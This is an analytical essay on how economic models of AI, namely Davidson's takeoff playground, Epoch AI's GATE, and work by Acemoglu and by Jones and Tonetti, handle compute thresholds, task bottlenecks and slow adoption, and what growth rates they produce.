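For 5% of tasks, the exponent on the gap is 9.5/7, which is greater than one. When the user multiplies both inputs by a thousand, the numerator grows a thousandfold but the denominator grows nearly twelve thousandfold, so the 5% threshold falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. A user who raises both inputs to make hard tasks harder therefore also lowers the requirement for easy tasks.

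Investment surges at 6%, which lies between the 5% and 10% thresholds. Interpolation puts the 6% threshold at 10^30.7 FLOP before the change and 10^29.7 after it, a tenfold drop. In the critic's run of the model, the investment surge comes about 2.5 years earlier. The extra money also brings the 20% milestone forward, although its threshold is unchanged.

This defeats the purpose of the change, which was to slow the later part of automation without affecting the next few years. Takeoff does get longer, but the boom in AI spending begins sooner than in Davidson's own run, so someone who compared only the early years would mistake the sceptic's settings for the more bullish ones. This earlier start can happen even when the user also makes the early tasks harder. Moving from a requirement of 3 × 10^29 and a gap of 100 to a requirement of 10^33 and a gap of 10^5 roughly triples the 20% threshold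 but lowers the 5% threshold by more than two-thirds.

The critic proposed a different set of thresholds. Each threshold below 20% is a fixed fraction of the 20% threshold, about 14% of it for the 10% threshold and about 4% of it for the 5% threshold. The 50% threshold is a weighted average of the full requirement (weighted about 0.5%) and the 20% threshold (about 99.5%). This gives the same numbers as the original code at Davidson's central settings, and the two versions differ only when the inputs change.

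| Effective compute needed (worked from both formulas) | Central settings | Harder late tasks, Davidson's code | Harder late tasks, critic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 10% of tasks | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 20% of tasks | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% of tasks | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 100% of tasks | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |

With the critic's version, the surge stays where it was and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. But this version is also arbitrary, because it puts nearly all the additional difficulty between 20% and 50% and hardly changes the step from 50% to 100%. A user who thinks only the last few tasks are very hard still can't express that. Davidson also reasonably replies that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above 20%, they probably do below it too.

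Davidson also had doubts about the original curve. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the step from about 1% to 20% of tasks is half as large, in factors of ten, as the step from 20% to 100%, though Davidson's best guess was that the two steps are about equal or the early one is larger. A large early step, however, could imply that AI in 2023 was already doing far more than its revenues suggested. Davidson suspected that the curve's exact shape mattered less than the size of the gap. That may be right for the length of takeoff, but the shape matters a good deal for when investment begins.

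Someone without access to the code can partly fix the problem by raising the investment threshold. With the harder late tasks entered, AI can do about 11% of tasks at 10^30.7 FLOP, so raising the threshold from 6% to 11% starts the investment surge at the same effective compute as before. AI would still take over the easiest research tasks too early. This correction is calculated here, not taken from a published run.

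### What "readily automate" measures

Even with corrected thresholds, a run still describes only what AI could do. "Readily" means, as before, that the change would be profitable and would take a willing organisation no more than a year. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. For example, a system that can do half of all tasks automates almost nothing if the world has only enough chips to run one copy.

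None of these conditions requires anyone to use the AI. Suppose an insurer could hand routine claims to an AI system after nine months of work on its records, and would save money by doing so, but its managers put the project off for fifteen years. If other insurers are in the same position and there are enough chips, the task counts as automatable from the beginning, and the fifteen-year delay doesn't affect the 20% or 100% dates. In the model's production functions, AI takes over the task as soon as it can, and the additional output pays for more chips.

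The one-year condition also changes the inputs that someone who expects organisations to adapt slowly should enter. If a job needs years of redesign before AI can do part of it, that part doesn't count until AI is good enough to fit into the existing workflow. By then, AI may be nearly good enough to do the whole job. Davidson therefore treats the difficulty of partial automation as a reason for a narrower FLOP gap. In this model, the central argument for slow diffusion, that firms take a long time to reorganise, supports a later and faster takeoff. With a gap of 100, Davidson's simple arithmetic gives a takeoff of two to three years even without help from AI.

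The growth figures also depend on immediate use. In the median simulation results, world output is doubling every 21 years when full automation is a decade away, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. Doubling every 8.4 years corresponds to growth of about 8.6% a year, well above the 5% ceiling for the slow-diffusion forecast. Davidson warns that immediate use probably makes these rates too high.

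The version of the model without AI automation comes closest to slow diffusion. Davidson suggests reading the eight-year result as the length of takeoff if companies built AI only for demonstrations and nobody put it to work. The full model gives 12 to 14 years on the same assumption. In these runs, AI capability advances to cover every cognitive task within about a decade even if the economy gets nothing from it, so slow use alone would not force capability to take several decades. The runs are too extreme to represent the normal-technology view, which expects people to adopt AI gradually. They also remove AI from AI research, where software engineers already use it heavily.

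In the 27-year scenario, 27 years is the time AI takes to become *able* to do the remaining tasks. The scenario is therefore not a match despite its similar length, because the target is for the deployed share to take 20 to 30 years to rise from 20% to 80%. For most of the 27 years, AI can't do many of the remaining tasks at any price, and faster adoption would help only by funding better AI. Davidson separately guesses that actual deployment would take roughly ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, but he made that judgement outside the model, and no setting in the playground reproduces it.

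## Setting the inputs of Epoch's GATE model

None of GATE's optional frictions puts any time between AI being able to do a task and people using it for that task. They can still make GATE look like a better place than Davidson's playground to enter slow diffusion, because several of them sound like the right kind of friction. Users can make it costly to build chip factories quickly, give investors doubts about AI, or stop workers from changing jobs. These settings slow growth, but with all of them on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year at the point where AI can do 40% of all work.

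### Three modules and a planner

The first of GATE's three modules converts spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Hardware advances improve only the chips people buy afterwards, while software advances also improve chips already in use. Both kinds of progress get harder and eventually stop. By default, hardware stops improving at 100,000 times its 2025 operations per dollar, and software at 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

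The second module converts effective compute into work. Larger training runs widen the range of tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Matching one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest.

The third module adds together the labour of people and digital workers on each task AI can do, and only people work on the rest. A CES formula like Davidson's combines the tasks into total labour, with ρ at −0.65 instead of Davidson's −0.5. Output depends on total labour and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. General productivity stays fixed, so no technology except AI improves.

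One imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and splits compute between training AI and running it. The best plan is the one with the highest total, over all years, of:

- e^(−(β − *g*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here *c* is consumption per person *t* years from the start, β is the discount rate (5% a year), *g* is population growth (0.25% a year) and η is 1.45. The first factor makes later consumption count for less. The second makes extra consumption worth less to people who already consume a lot. If consumption doubles, another dollar is worth only about 37% as much as before. So the planner gives up consumption today only for a large gain later, such as the very large gain from AI that can do all work.

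The planner also knows from the first year how much compute full automation will take. It therefore starts at once with AI investment far above what companies actually spend, whereas Davidson's investors wait for a threshold. Epoch AI warns in its current documentation that this can make the first simulated years look quite different from the present.

GATE has no AI research loop like Davidson's. Research speeds up when the planner spends more on it, whether people or machines do the work, so AI helps AI research only by making the world richer. Fast growth in GATE therefore can't come from AI rapidly improving itself, one of the mechanisms a sceptic is most likely to doubt.

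### No step between able and used

Let *C* be effective compute, *T* the AGI training requirement, and *S* the level of compute at which AI starts to take over further tasks. The automatable share *f* is:

- 10%, if *C* is below *S*
- 10% + 90% × (log *C* − log *S*) / (log *T* − log *S*), if *C* is between *S* and *T*
- 100%, if *C* is above *T*

GATE's tasks include physical work, unlike Davidson's. The initial 10% is Epoch AI's estimate of how much work computers already do, which it infers mainly from the share of world output spent on computing.

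Time doesn't appear in this function, so once compute reaches the level a task needs, the planner can assign digital workers to it in the same year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that "automation" in their results means AI can do the tasks, whether or not it does them. Both worked on GATE, so the clarification is useful, but it doesn't add a delay. The growth rates they report come from runs in which the planner uses AI wherever that is worthwhile.

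The nearest thing to a lag in GATE is the extra computing needed to run AI on tasks beyond its training. An AI system can do some of these tasks if it runs for longer, but at the default settings a task at the very edge of its ability takes 100,000 times the minimum computing. The planner may therefore use little AI for such a task at first. The penalty shrinks as training runs grow, and it disappears once the largest run is about 300 times bigger. More computing would end this lag sooner, but it wouldn't shorten a delay caused by managers who put off using the AI.

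### A worked example

Users don't enter *S* directly. They enter the AGI training requirement and a "FLOP gap fraction", which says how much of the distance from the largest training run at the start to the requirement is taken up by rising automation. The distance is in factors of ten. With the default settings the calculation goes as follows:

1. The largest run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^25.7, and the requirement is 10^36.5. The distance is 10.8 factors of ten.
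2. The gap fraction is 0.55, so automation rises over the last 5.9 of them.
3. It therefore starts near 10^30.6 FLOP.
4. The remaining 90% of tasks are spread evenly over 5.9 factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points.

A sceptic might set both inputs to the top of their ranges, with a requirement of 10^41 FLOP and a gap fraction of 0.8. The distance becomes 15.3 factors of ten, and automation rises over the last 12.2 of them. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds only about 7 points to automation, which is the slow rise the sceptic wanted. But automation now starts near 10^28.8 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute it needed before.

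| Effective compute (worked from GATE's formula) | Default: 10^36.5, gap 0.55 | 10^41, gap 0.8 | 10^41, gap 0.68 | 10^41, gap 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10% | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^32 | 32% | 34% | 22% | 10% |
| 10^34 | 62% | 49% | 39% | 10% |
| 10^36 | 92% | 63% | 57% | 26% |
| 10^38 | 100% | 78% | 74% | 56% |

With the sceptic's settings, AI can do more tasks than in the default run until compute reaches about 10^32.3 FLOP, when AI can do 36% of tasks. The higher requirement alone would delay the start of automation to about 10^32.6 FLOP, but the wider gap more than cancels this delay. Davidson's playground has a similar problem. In GATE, a user who wants to make only the later tasks harder can enter 10^41 with a gap fraction of about 0.68, which leaves the start unchanged and cuts the gain per tenfold increase in compute to about 9 percentage points.

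Further automation is also closer to starting than these exponents suggest, because the thresholds apply to compute after an adjustment for longer thinking. At the default settings, this adjustment multiplies a training run's compute by about 300, so the largest run of early 2025 counts as 10^28.2. That figure has to grow about 230-fold for further automation to start in the model's default run, but less than fourfold with the sceptic's settings.

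The gradual rise in the 0.8 column looks rather like the slow-diffusion forecast, but *f* can't be relabeled as the deployed share because it depends on compute. A planner who bought a hundred times as much compute would raise "adoption" by 15 points, even though new chips can't make hospitals rewrite their procedures.

Epoch AI's defaults are already more gradual than Davidson's. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes 5.3 factors of ten in GATE, compared with 4 in Davidson's central setting, although the two lists of tasks differ. In the current documentation, the requirement is still 10^36.5, the gap fraction 55% and the initial share about 10%, so the example still holds. Epoch AI has raised the top of its plausible range for the software efficiency ceiling from 10^8 to 10^12, but the default is still 10^4.

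### Inputs that look like slow diffusion

The table gives the paper's ranges for the inputs a sceptic is most likely to try. The last three rows are optional add-ons, which are off in the default run.

| Input | Default | Range | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33–10^41 | Difficulty of the hardest tasks |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | How gradually tasks come within AI's reach |
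| Initial automatable share | 10% | 5–20% | Work computers can already do |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | How far scarce tasks hold back output |
| Steepness of chip adjustment costs | 4 | 3–5 | Difficulty of expanding chip supply quickly |
| Chip adjustment timescale | 2 years | 1–4 years | Time the supply chain needs to expand |
| Research wedge | 8, when on | 2–20 | Benefits of research that developers can't capture |
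| Investor uncertainty | Off | User sets ceilings and probabilities | Doubt about how many tasks AI will ever do |
| No labour reallocation | Off | On or off | Workers who can't move to other tasks |

In GATE, **adjustment costs** are the extra cost of adding chips quickly, since factories, specialised machines and data centres take time to build. They are not the cost of adapting to AI. At the default settings, if the planner adds 10% to the world's stock of chips in a year, each added chip costs about 1.3 times the normal price. Adding 50% raises the price to 3.75 times normal, and adding 100% to ten times. With the slowest settings in the range, adding 100% raises it to about 156 times normal. (These figures are calculated from GATE's formula.) These costs delay capable AI by making compute scarce, but firms still use whatever AI exists as soon as it is profitable.

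GATE has a milder version for ordinary capital, in which doubling the stock in one year costs 1.5 times the normal price. This is closer to rebuilding a factory around electric motors. But digital workers in the model don't have to wait for the rebuilding, and a user who thinks they should can't use this input to add that delay.

**The research wedge** is an add-on that represents the problem that competitors and the public get much of the benefit of research, so companies do less of it than would be best for society. It makes the planner act as though research spending were worth only a fraction of its true value. According to the description in Epoch AI's paper of how it solves the model, this is the add-on's only effect, but the current documentation says it also makes research less productive.

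In either case the wedge has a weak slowing effect. Progress in hardware and software depends on spending only to the power 0.14, so treating ten dollars of research as one makes progress look about 28% slower (a worked calculation). Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely changed the planner's initial investment. The wedge may even have the wrong sign. An economist's review published by Epoch AI notes that firms in a winner-take-all race may spend too much on research, and that they don't bear the full cost of AI's risks.

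**Investor uncertainty** concerns how much AI will ever be able to do. The planner considers several possible ceilings, such as 30% or 100% of tasks, and invests less because the investment may yield little. The true ceiling in the simulation is always the highest one considered. Once AI passes 30%, a planner who considered only those two ceilings knows that full automation is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on this doubt. Investors could be certain that AI will soon be able to process every insurance claim and still expect insurers to take 20 years to let it do so. The add-on can't represent those investors, because AI in GATE starts bringing in money as soon as it can do the work.

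**No labour reallocation** comes closest to the slow-diffusion forecast, because it at least concerns people and institutions. By default, workers move instantly from tasks AI has taken over to tasks that still need them. With the add-on, they never move, so the tasks that still need people gain no workers. If AI can do 40% of tasks, even unlimited AI work can raise total labour only about 2.2-fold, compared with 3.7-fold when workers can move (calculated from GATE's formula). Epoch AI calls both cases extreme. The friction also comes at the wrong stage, since workers are stuck after AI has taken over their tasks, while the long wait in electrification came before the new technology took over the work.

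Even combining all four brakes gives the user no input for the adoption delay. The closest policies the paper suggests, limits on training runs or taxes on hardware, also act on AI development. It leaves to future versions of the model any rule that would stop AI from doing the work of a lawyer or judge.

### What the published runs give

Potlogea and Ho report results for the default settings and for a second run with all three add-ons. The second run has a research wedge of 10 and no labour reallocation. Its planner starts with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do all of them.

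| Published run | Point in the run | World economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2027 | 23% a year |
| Default | AI can do 30% of tasks | Can exceed 20% a year |
| Default | AI can do roughly 50–70% of tasks | Passes 30% a year |
| All three add-ons | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% a year |
| All three add-ons | Around full automation | Explosive: above 30% a year |

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they designed the add-ons to "tame" the model. The add-ons make a large difference, but 12% growth is still more than twice the 5% ceiling for the slow-diffusion forecast and would double the economy in about six years. Potlogea and Ho compare it to the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The comparison is helpful, but those economies were catching up with richer ones, whereas here the whole world would be growing that fast.

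The 40% mark is a poor place to look for the effect of investor uncertainty. By then AI has passed the 30% ceiling, so the planner is no longer uncertain, though lower investment in earlier years still leaves less compute than there would have been. More importantly, AI is already doing the tasks it can do. On the slow-diffusion forecast, people might be using AI for only a few per cent of work when it first becomes able to do 40%. The 12% figure is decent evidence that these particular brakes can't hold growth down once people use AI widely, but it doesn't show how quickly that will happen.

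### Why extreme settings still give a boom

In Empiricrafting's 2025 podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried to get a slow result from the interactive version of GATE. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values the site allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. He objected that a model should at least allow for no takeoff, even if its builders think one is likely.

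This is a strong objection to the input ranges, although part of the result may come from the trap described above. Benzell doesn't list every setting, but if he combined the widest gap with the highest requirement, these pessimistic settings would have made automation start almost immediately. With the narrowest gap instead, automation would not have started until about 10^34.9 FLOP.

In a simpler experiment, Fradkin lowered the gap fraction from 55% to 40% and left the requirement alone. This raises the start of automation from 10^30.6 to 10^32.2 FLOP, about a fortyfold increase, but the surge in growth moved only from 2027 to 2028 because the planner was building up compute so quickly. Epoch AI had originally chosen the gap so that automation would start at roughly the scale of training run that trends would reach after a decade. In the default simulation, automation starts within the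 first few years because of the planner's spending and the allowance for longer thinking.

According to the current documentation, a user can run the model without full automation by putting all the probability in the uncertainty add-on on a ceiling of, say, 80%, so that AI never does the rest. If the ceiling is high enough, Epoch AI generally finds that the dynamics before AI reaches it are similar to those with full automation. A very low ceiling would presumably prevent a boom, but only by assuming weak AI.

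Results from inputs at the ends of the ranges also need checking, because the solver searches for the planner's best plan by trial and improvement and sometimes settles on a bad one. Epoch AI advises particular care with ρ, η and the FLOP gap. In an older documentation page, it suggests changing an input slightly when a result looks strange. If the path changes a lot, the solver may be at fault. Sceptics need this check more than most users because their values tend to lie at the ends of the ranges.

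### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the takeoff in GATE is too slow. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt spent about three hours reviewing a draft, and in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* he objected that its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. He couldn't see how more capable AI would speed up research or the building of chip factories in the model. GATE's preset for the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than his median forecast, and he suspected that no change to the inputs would fix this. Potlogea and Ho partly confirm the point. A rapid software-driven takeoff is possible in GATE only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% a year, so the model can't represent AI that improves quickly while the economy lags.

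Greenblatt and the normal-technology camp therefore run into the same limitation of GATE, despite their opposing views. GATE ties AI research, capability, use and the economy together through the planner's budget. Greenblatt wants a model in which AI research can move much faster than the economy, while the normal-technology camp wants one in which capability can move much faster than use.

The economist who reviewed the draft was much more favourable and recommended publication, calling the model "an impressive achievement". The reviewer's main criticism was that ρ stays constant, although the relationship between people and AI is likely to change. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thought many of the qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time. Choosing a different default value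 would not resolve this, because no single value of ρ can describe both stages. The reviewer also asked for more discussion of new kinds of work.

On Empiricrafting, Benzell and Fradkin raised several objections that bear more directly on diffusion. AI in GATE can do physical jobs without anyone building robots first. The planner also never trains the same model twice, so Benzell would divide the training compute among five leading laboratories. At the default settings, cutting training compute fivefold lowers the automatable share by about 11 percentage points at any given level of total compute (a worked calculation), although Benzell accepts that the division might delay events by only a year. He also wanted the model to include a government control over how readily compute turns into automation, which could represent licensing or safety checks. That would be closer to an adoption delay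 than anything now in the model. Both economists also thought GATE too cautious in one respect, because its AI never improves other technology or makes ordinary machines more productive.

Potlogea and Ho accept that the model leaves out diffusion and robotics. They reply that it also leaves out accelerating forces, and that each brake they add makes it fairer to ask whether they are "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". That worry is reasonable when modellers add brakes because the growth rate looks too high, and it applies to the three add-ons as well. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the truth lies in the middle, because the omissions may differ in size.

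The worry applies less to an adoption delay, because the evidence from factory motors and office computers doesn't depend on what anyone wants GATE to predict. Leaving the delay out is also a choice, since it sets the delay to zero. A modeller can avoid being accused of forcing the result by setting the length of the delay from historical cases before looking at its effect on growth.

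## Slowing growth through tasks that AI cannot yet do

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE lets a user delay adoption, but both include the constraint on growth that economists cite most often, the work AI can't do yet. A restaurant with free bookkeeping and instant marketing still serves only as many dinners as its kitchen can cook. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes to them much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts. A user can strengthen the effect of weak links, and so slow growth, by making the substitution parameter, ρ, more negative.

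### The ceiling on combined labour

In Epoch AI's formula for GATE, combined labour *T* depends on the work *Tᵢ* that goes into each task:

- *T* = (average of *Tᵢ*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

If people do every task and *L* workers spread themselves evenly, every *Tᵢ* equals *L*, and so does *T*. If AI can then do an unlimited amount of work on a share *f* of the tasks, a negative ρ makes those tasks drop out, as in Davidson's formula, and only the remaining 1 − *f* count. The ceiling depends on what happens to the workers whose tasks AI has taken over.

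- If they can't move, each remaining task still has *L* workers, and *T* = [(1 − *f*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ) × *L*.
- If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has *L* / (1 − *f*) workers, and *T* = (1 − *f*)^((1−ρ)/ρ) × *L*.

| Highest possible combined labour, start = 1 (worked from the formulas) | ρ = −0.65, GATE's default | ρ = −5, the bottom of GATE's range |
|---|---|---|
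| AI does 50% of tasks, workers move | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| AI does 50%, workers can't move | 2.9 | 1.15 |
| AI does 90%, workers move | 345 | 16 |
| AI does 90%, workers can't move | 35 | 1.6 |
| AI does 99%, workers move | about 119,000 | 251 |
| AI does 99%, workers can't move | about 1,190 | 2.5 |
| AI does 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At 90% automation, the ceilings range from 1.6 to 345. Letting workers move to the remaining tasks raises the ceiling tenfold whatever the value of ρ, so the assumption about whether workers can move matters about as much as ρ. Output would rise by less than combined labour unless buildings and machines kept up.

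When AI does 100% of tasks, no human tasks remain to limit growth, so every ceiling disappears. With ρ at −5 and workers unable to switch tasks, the ceiling stays low until automation is almost complete, and is still only 4 when AI does 99.9% of tasks.

The formulas also contain no dates. With ρ = −5 and workers who move, combined labour can rise at most sixteenfold by the time AI does 90% of tasks. That limits growth in combined labour to 32% a year if AI gets there in ten years, and to 5.7% a year if it takes fifty. Since ρ is the same in both cases, the slower growth comes entirely from the slower rise in *f*. Anyone who bases a slow forecast on weak links therefore still has to explain why AI takes so long to reach the last tasks.

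### Evidence on ρ

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ. GATE's default ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, and a ρ of −5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Any σ below one means that weak links limit output.

Nobody can measure σ between tasks directly, because no statistics record the output of each task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) infer it from how easily firms swap machines for workers. When wages rise, firms can do less of the tasks that need people, and they can also give some of those tasks to machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, so they should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. The estimates they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7, and they choose 0.3 for tasks, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3.

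They also point to what businesses pay for computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other kinds of work, its share should have grown. This is good evidence that σ was below one for computers, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6, and those computers did a much narrower range of tasks than AI does now.

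Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that some estimates are above one, which would mean there are no weak links. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, so the choice is not settled even among people who take weak links seriously. The choice matters because, with AI doing 90% of tasks and workers unable to move, the ceiling is 2.7 if σ is 0.3 and 10 if it is 0.5.

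A calculation by Jones and Tonetti shows how small the gains can look. Suppose AI did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and that such work accounts for a third of all costs in the economy. The formula for workers who can't move, with the cost share in place of *f*, gives:

- output, as a multiple of today's: (1 / (1 − 1/3))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.3 this is a gain of about 19%, which the paper rounds down to 18%. In the version that Jones and Tonetti presented in January 2026, σ was 0.5 and the gain was 50%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, from a later article by Jones, but for replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result only if σ is about 0.2, so the tighter assumed bottleneck offsets the larger automated share.

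The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved to physical tasks and doubled the labour there, with the same stock of machines, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% (a worked calculation). Spread over ten years, a 19% gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, and a 48% gain adds about 4. Added to 3% growth, the first gives about 4.8% a year, just under the slow-diffusion forecast's 5% ceiling, and the second gives about 7%.

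### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets a much smaller number without simulating anything. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that a small cost saving raises productivity by the size of the saving times the share of the economy it affects. The arithmetic is short:

1. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by what workers earn for them.
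2. Using it will be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks AI saves about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the ten years.

That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of the inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

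The main objection is that the inputs reflect only early AI. The 27% comes from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers' questions with the help of early chatbots, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Using these figures for a whole decade assumes that AI will not come to do many more tasks, or do them much more cheaply. AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index show that this assumption is already wrong for some paid work.

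Even if AI improved enough to double both the share of tasks it affects and the cost saving on those tasks, the estimated gain would rise to only about 2.6% over ten years. A 20% gain would require AI to halve costs on 40% of tasks, and the theorem, which holds for small changes, would no longer be reliable for a change that large.

A Carnegie Endowment chart groups Acemoglu with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the patient". They may well agree about the next ten years, but for different reasons. The closest thing to slow adoption in Acemoglu's calculation is the step from 20% of tasks to 4.6%, which depends on profitability. Cheaper AI would make more of those tasks profitable straight away, but it would do much less to speed up the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

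Korinek and colleagues show how much their model's results can change when they hold σ at 0.5 and vary only the inputs. The model has separate inputs for how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

| Published scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

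They place the modest scenario only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the American economy grows by 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and note that AI's muted effects on jobs so far would fit either a modest future or the beginning of an extreme one.

### Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations

The 19% calculation is static, but Jones and Tonetti also have a model that runs over time. In it, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. "Machines" include everything from tractors to AI. A fixed share of output funds research that improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and so funds more research.

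To set the speed of this loop, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several sectors and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each past decade. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Together with productivity statistics, this implies that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

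Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. When they halve ChatGPT's automation rate as a check, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then run the model forward with two calibrations (sets of inputs fitted to data). In one, AI continues the earlier pattern of automation, and machines keep improving as they have in private business. In the other, AI breaks with that pattern, and machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The user therefore selects a "normal" future by choosing which part of economic history AI will resemble.

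| Published runs, March 2026 | AI continues past automation | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
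| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income only means that the equations have stopped describing a possible economy, but the years before that point are still a boom.

Since σ is 0.3 in both columns, weak links can't explain the difference between them. It comes from how fast machines improve, which determines how fast they take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the research loop in one number, Φ:

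- Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x* / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here *x* is the initial automation rate, 0.5% is how much people improve each year, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 1 if AI continues the trend of earlier automation and about 2 if it breaks with that trend.

A higher σ also raises Φ. With σ at 0.5, the continuation case would have a Φ of about 1.3 (a worked calculation) and would eventually explode, though that can take a very long time. The January version, with σ at 0.5 and a single calibration based on past automation, put output only 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060, compared with 13% in 2060 in the March version. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of σ, because each version refits its other inputs to the same history. Still, moving σ from 0.5 to 0.3 changed the forecast for the next few decades far less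 than moving from private business to computers.

Whether some tasks always require people makes little difference to growth at first. Jones and Tonetti modelled three cases, in which people keep 3% of tasks permanently, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task. If AI continues the trend of past automation, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth in the economy with permanent human tasks eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, which is lower than today's growth rate.

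The draft includes a warning that these numbers may change. In newer runs in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the faster case reaches 13%, while the continuation case has hardly changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor, dates the 13% figure to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in the version it discusses.

The post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some jobs for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter. This is right about the model, where the ceilings disappear once no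 tasks need humans. The date is much less certain because it relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. The historical data can't show whether it will, since they end between 2017 and 2023.

### Matching growth and missing diffusion

The continuation case fits the slow-diffusion forecast's growth targets well. Adding the model's 1% population growth to its growth in income per person gives total output growth of about 3% at first and 3.5% by 2075, if the United States can stand in for the world. The faster case exceeds the 5% ceiling from the start.

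The targets for use are harder to meet. Firms in the model switch to machines as soon as doing so is profitable, so the automation rate is also the rate of deployment. The second row below counts only the tasks people do today and holds each automation rate at its starting value. The rates rise in the model, so the model's actual times would be shorter than those shown.

| | Target | AI continues past automation | AI breaks with the past |
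|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in total output | 3–5% | 3–3.5% up to 2075 | Above 5% |
| Time for machines to go from 20% to 80% of today's human tasks (worked calculation) | 20–30 years | Up to about 80 years | Up to about 35 years |
| Delay between being able to do a task and being used for it | 20–40 years | None | None |

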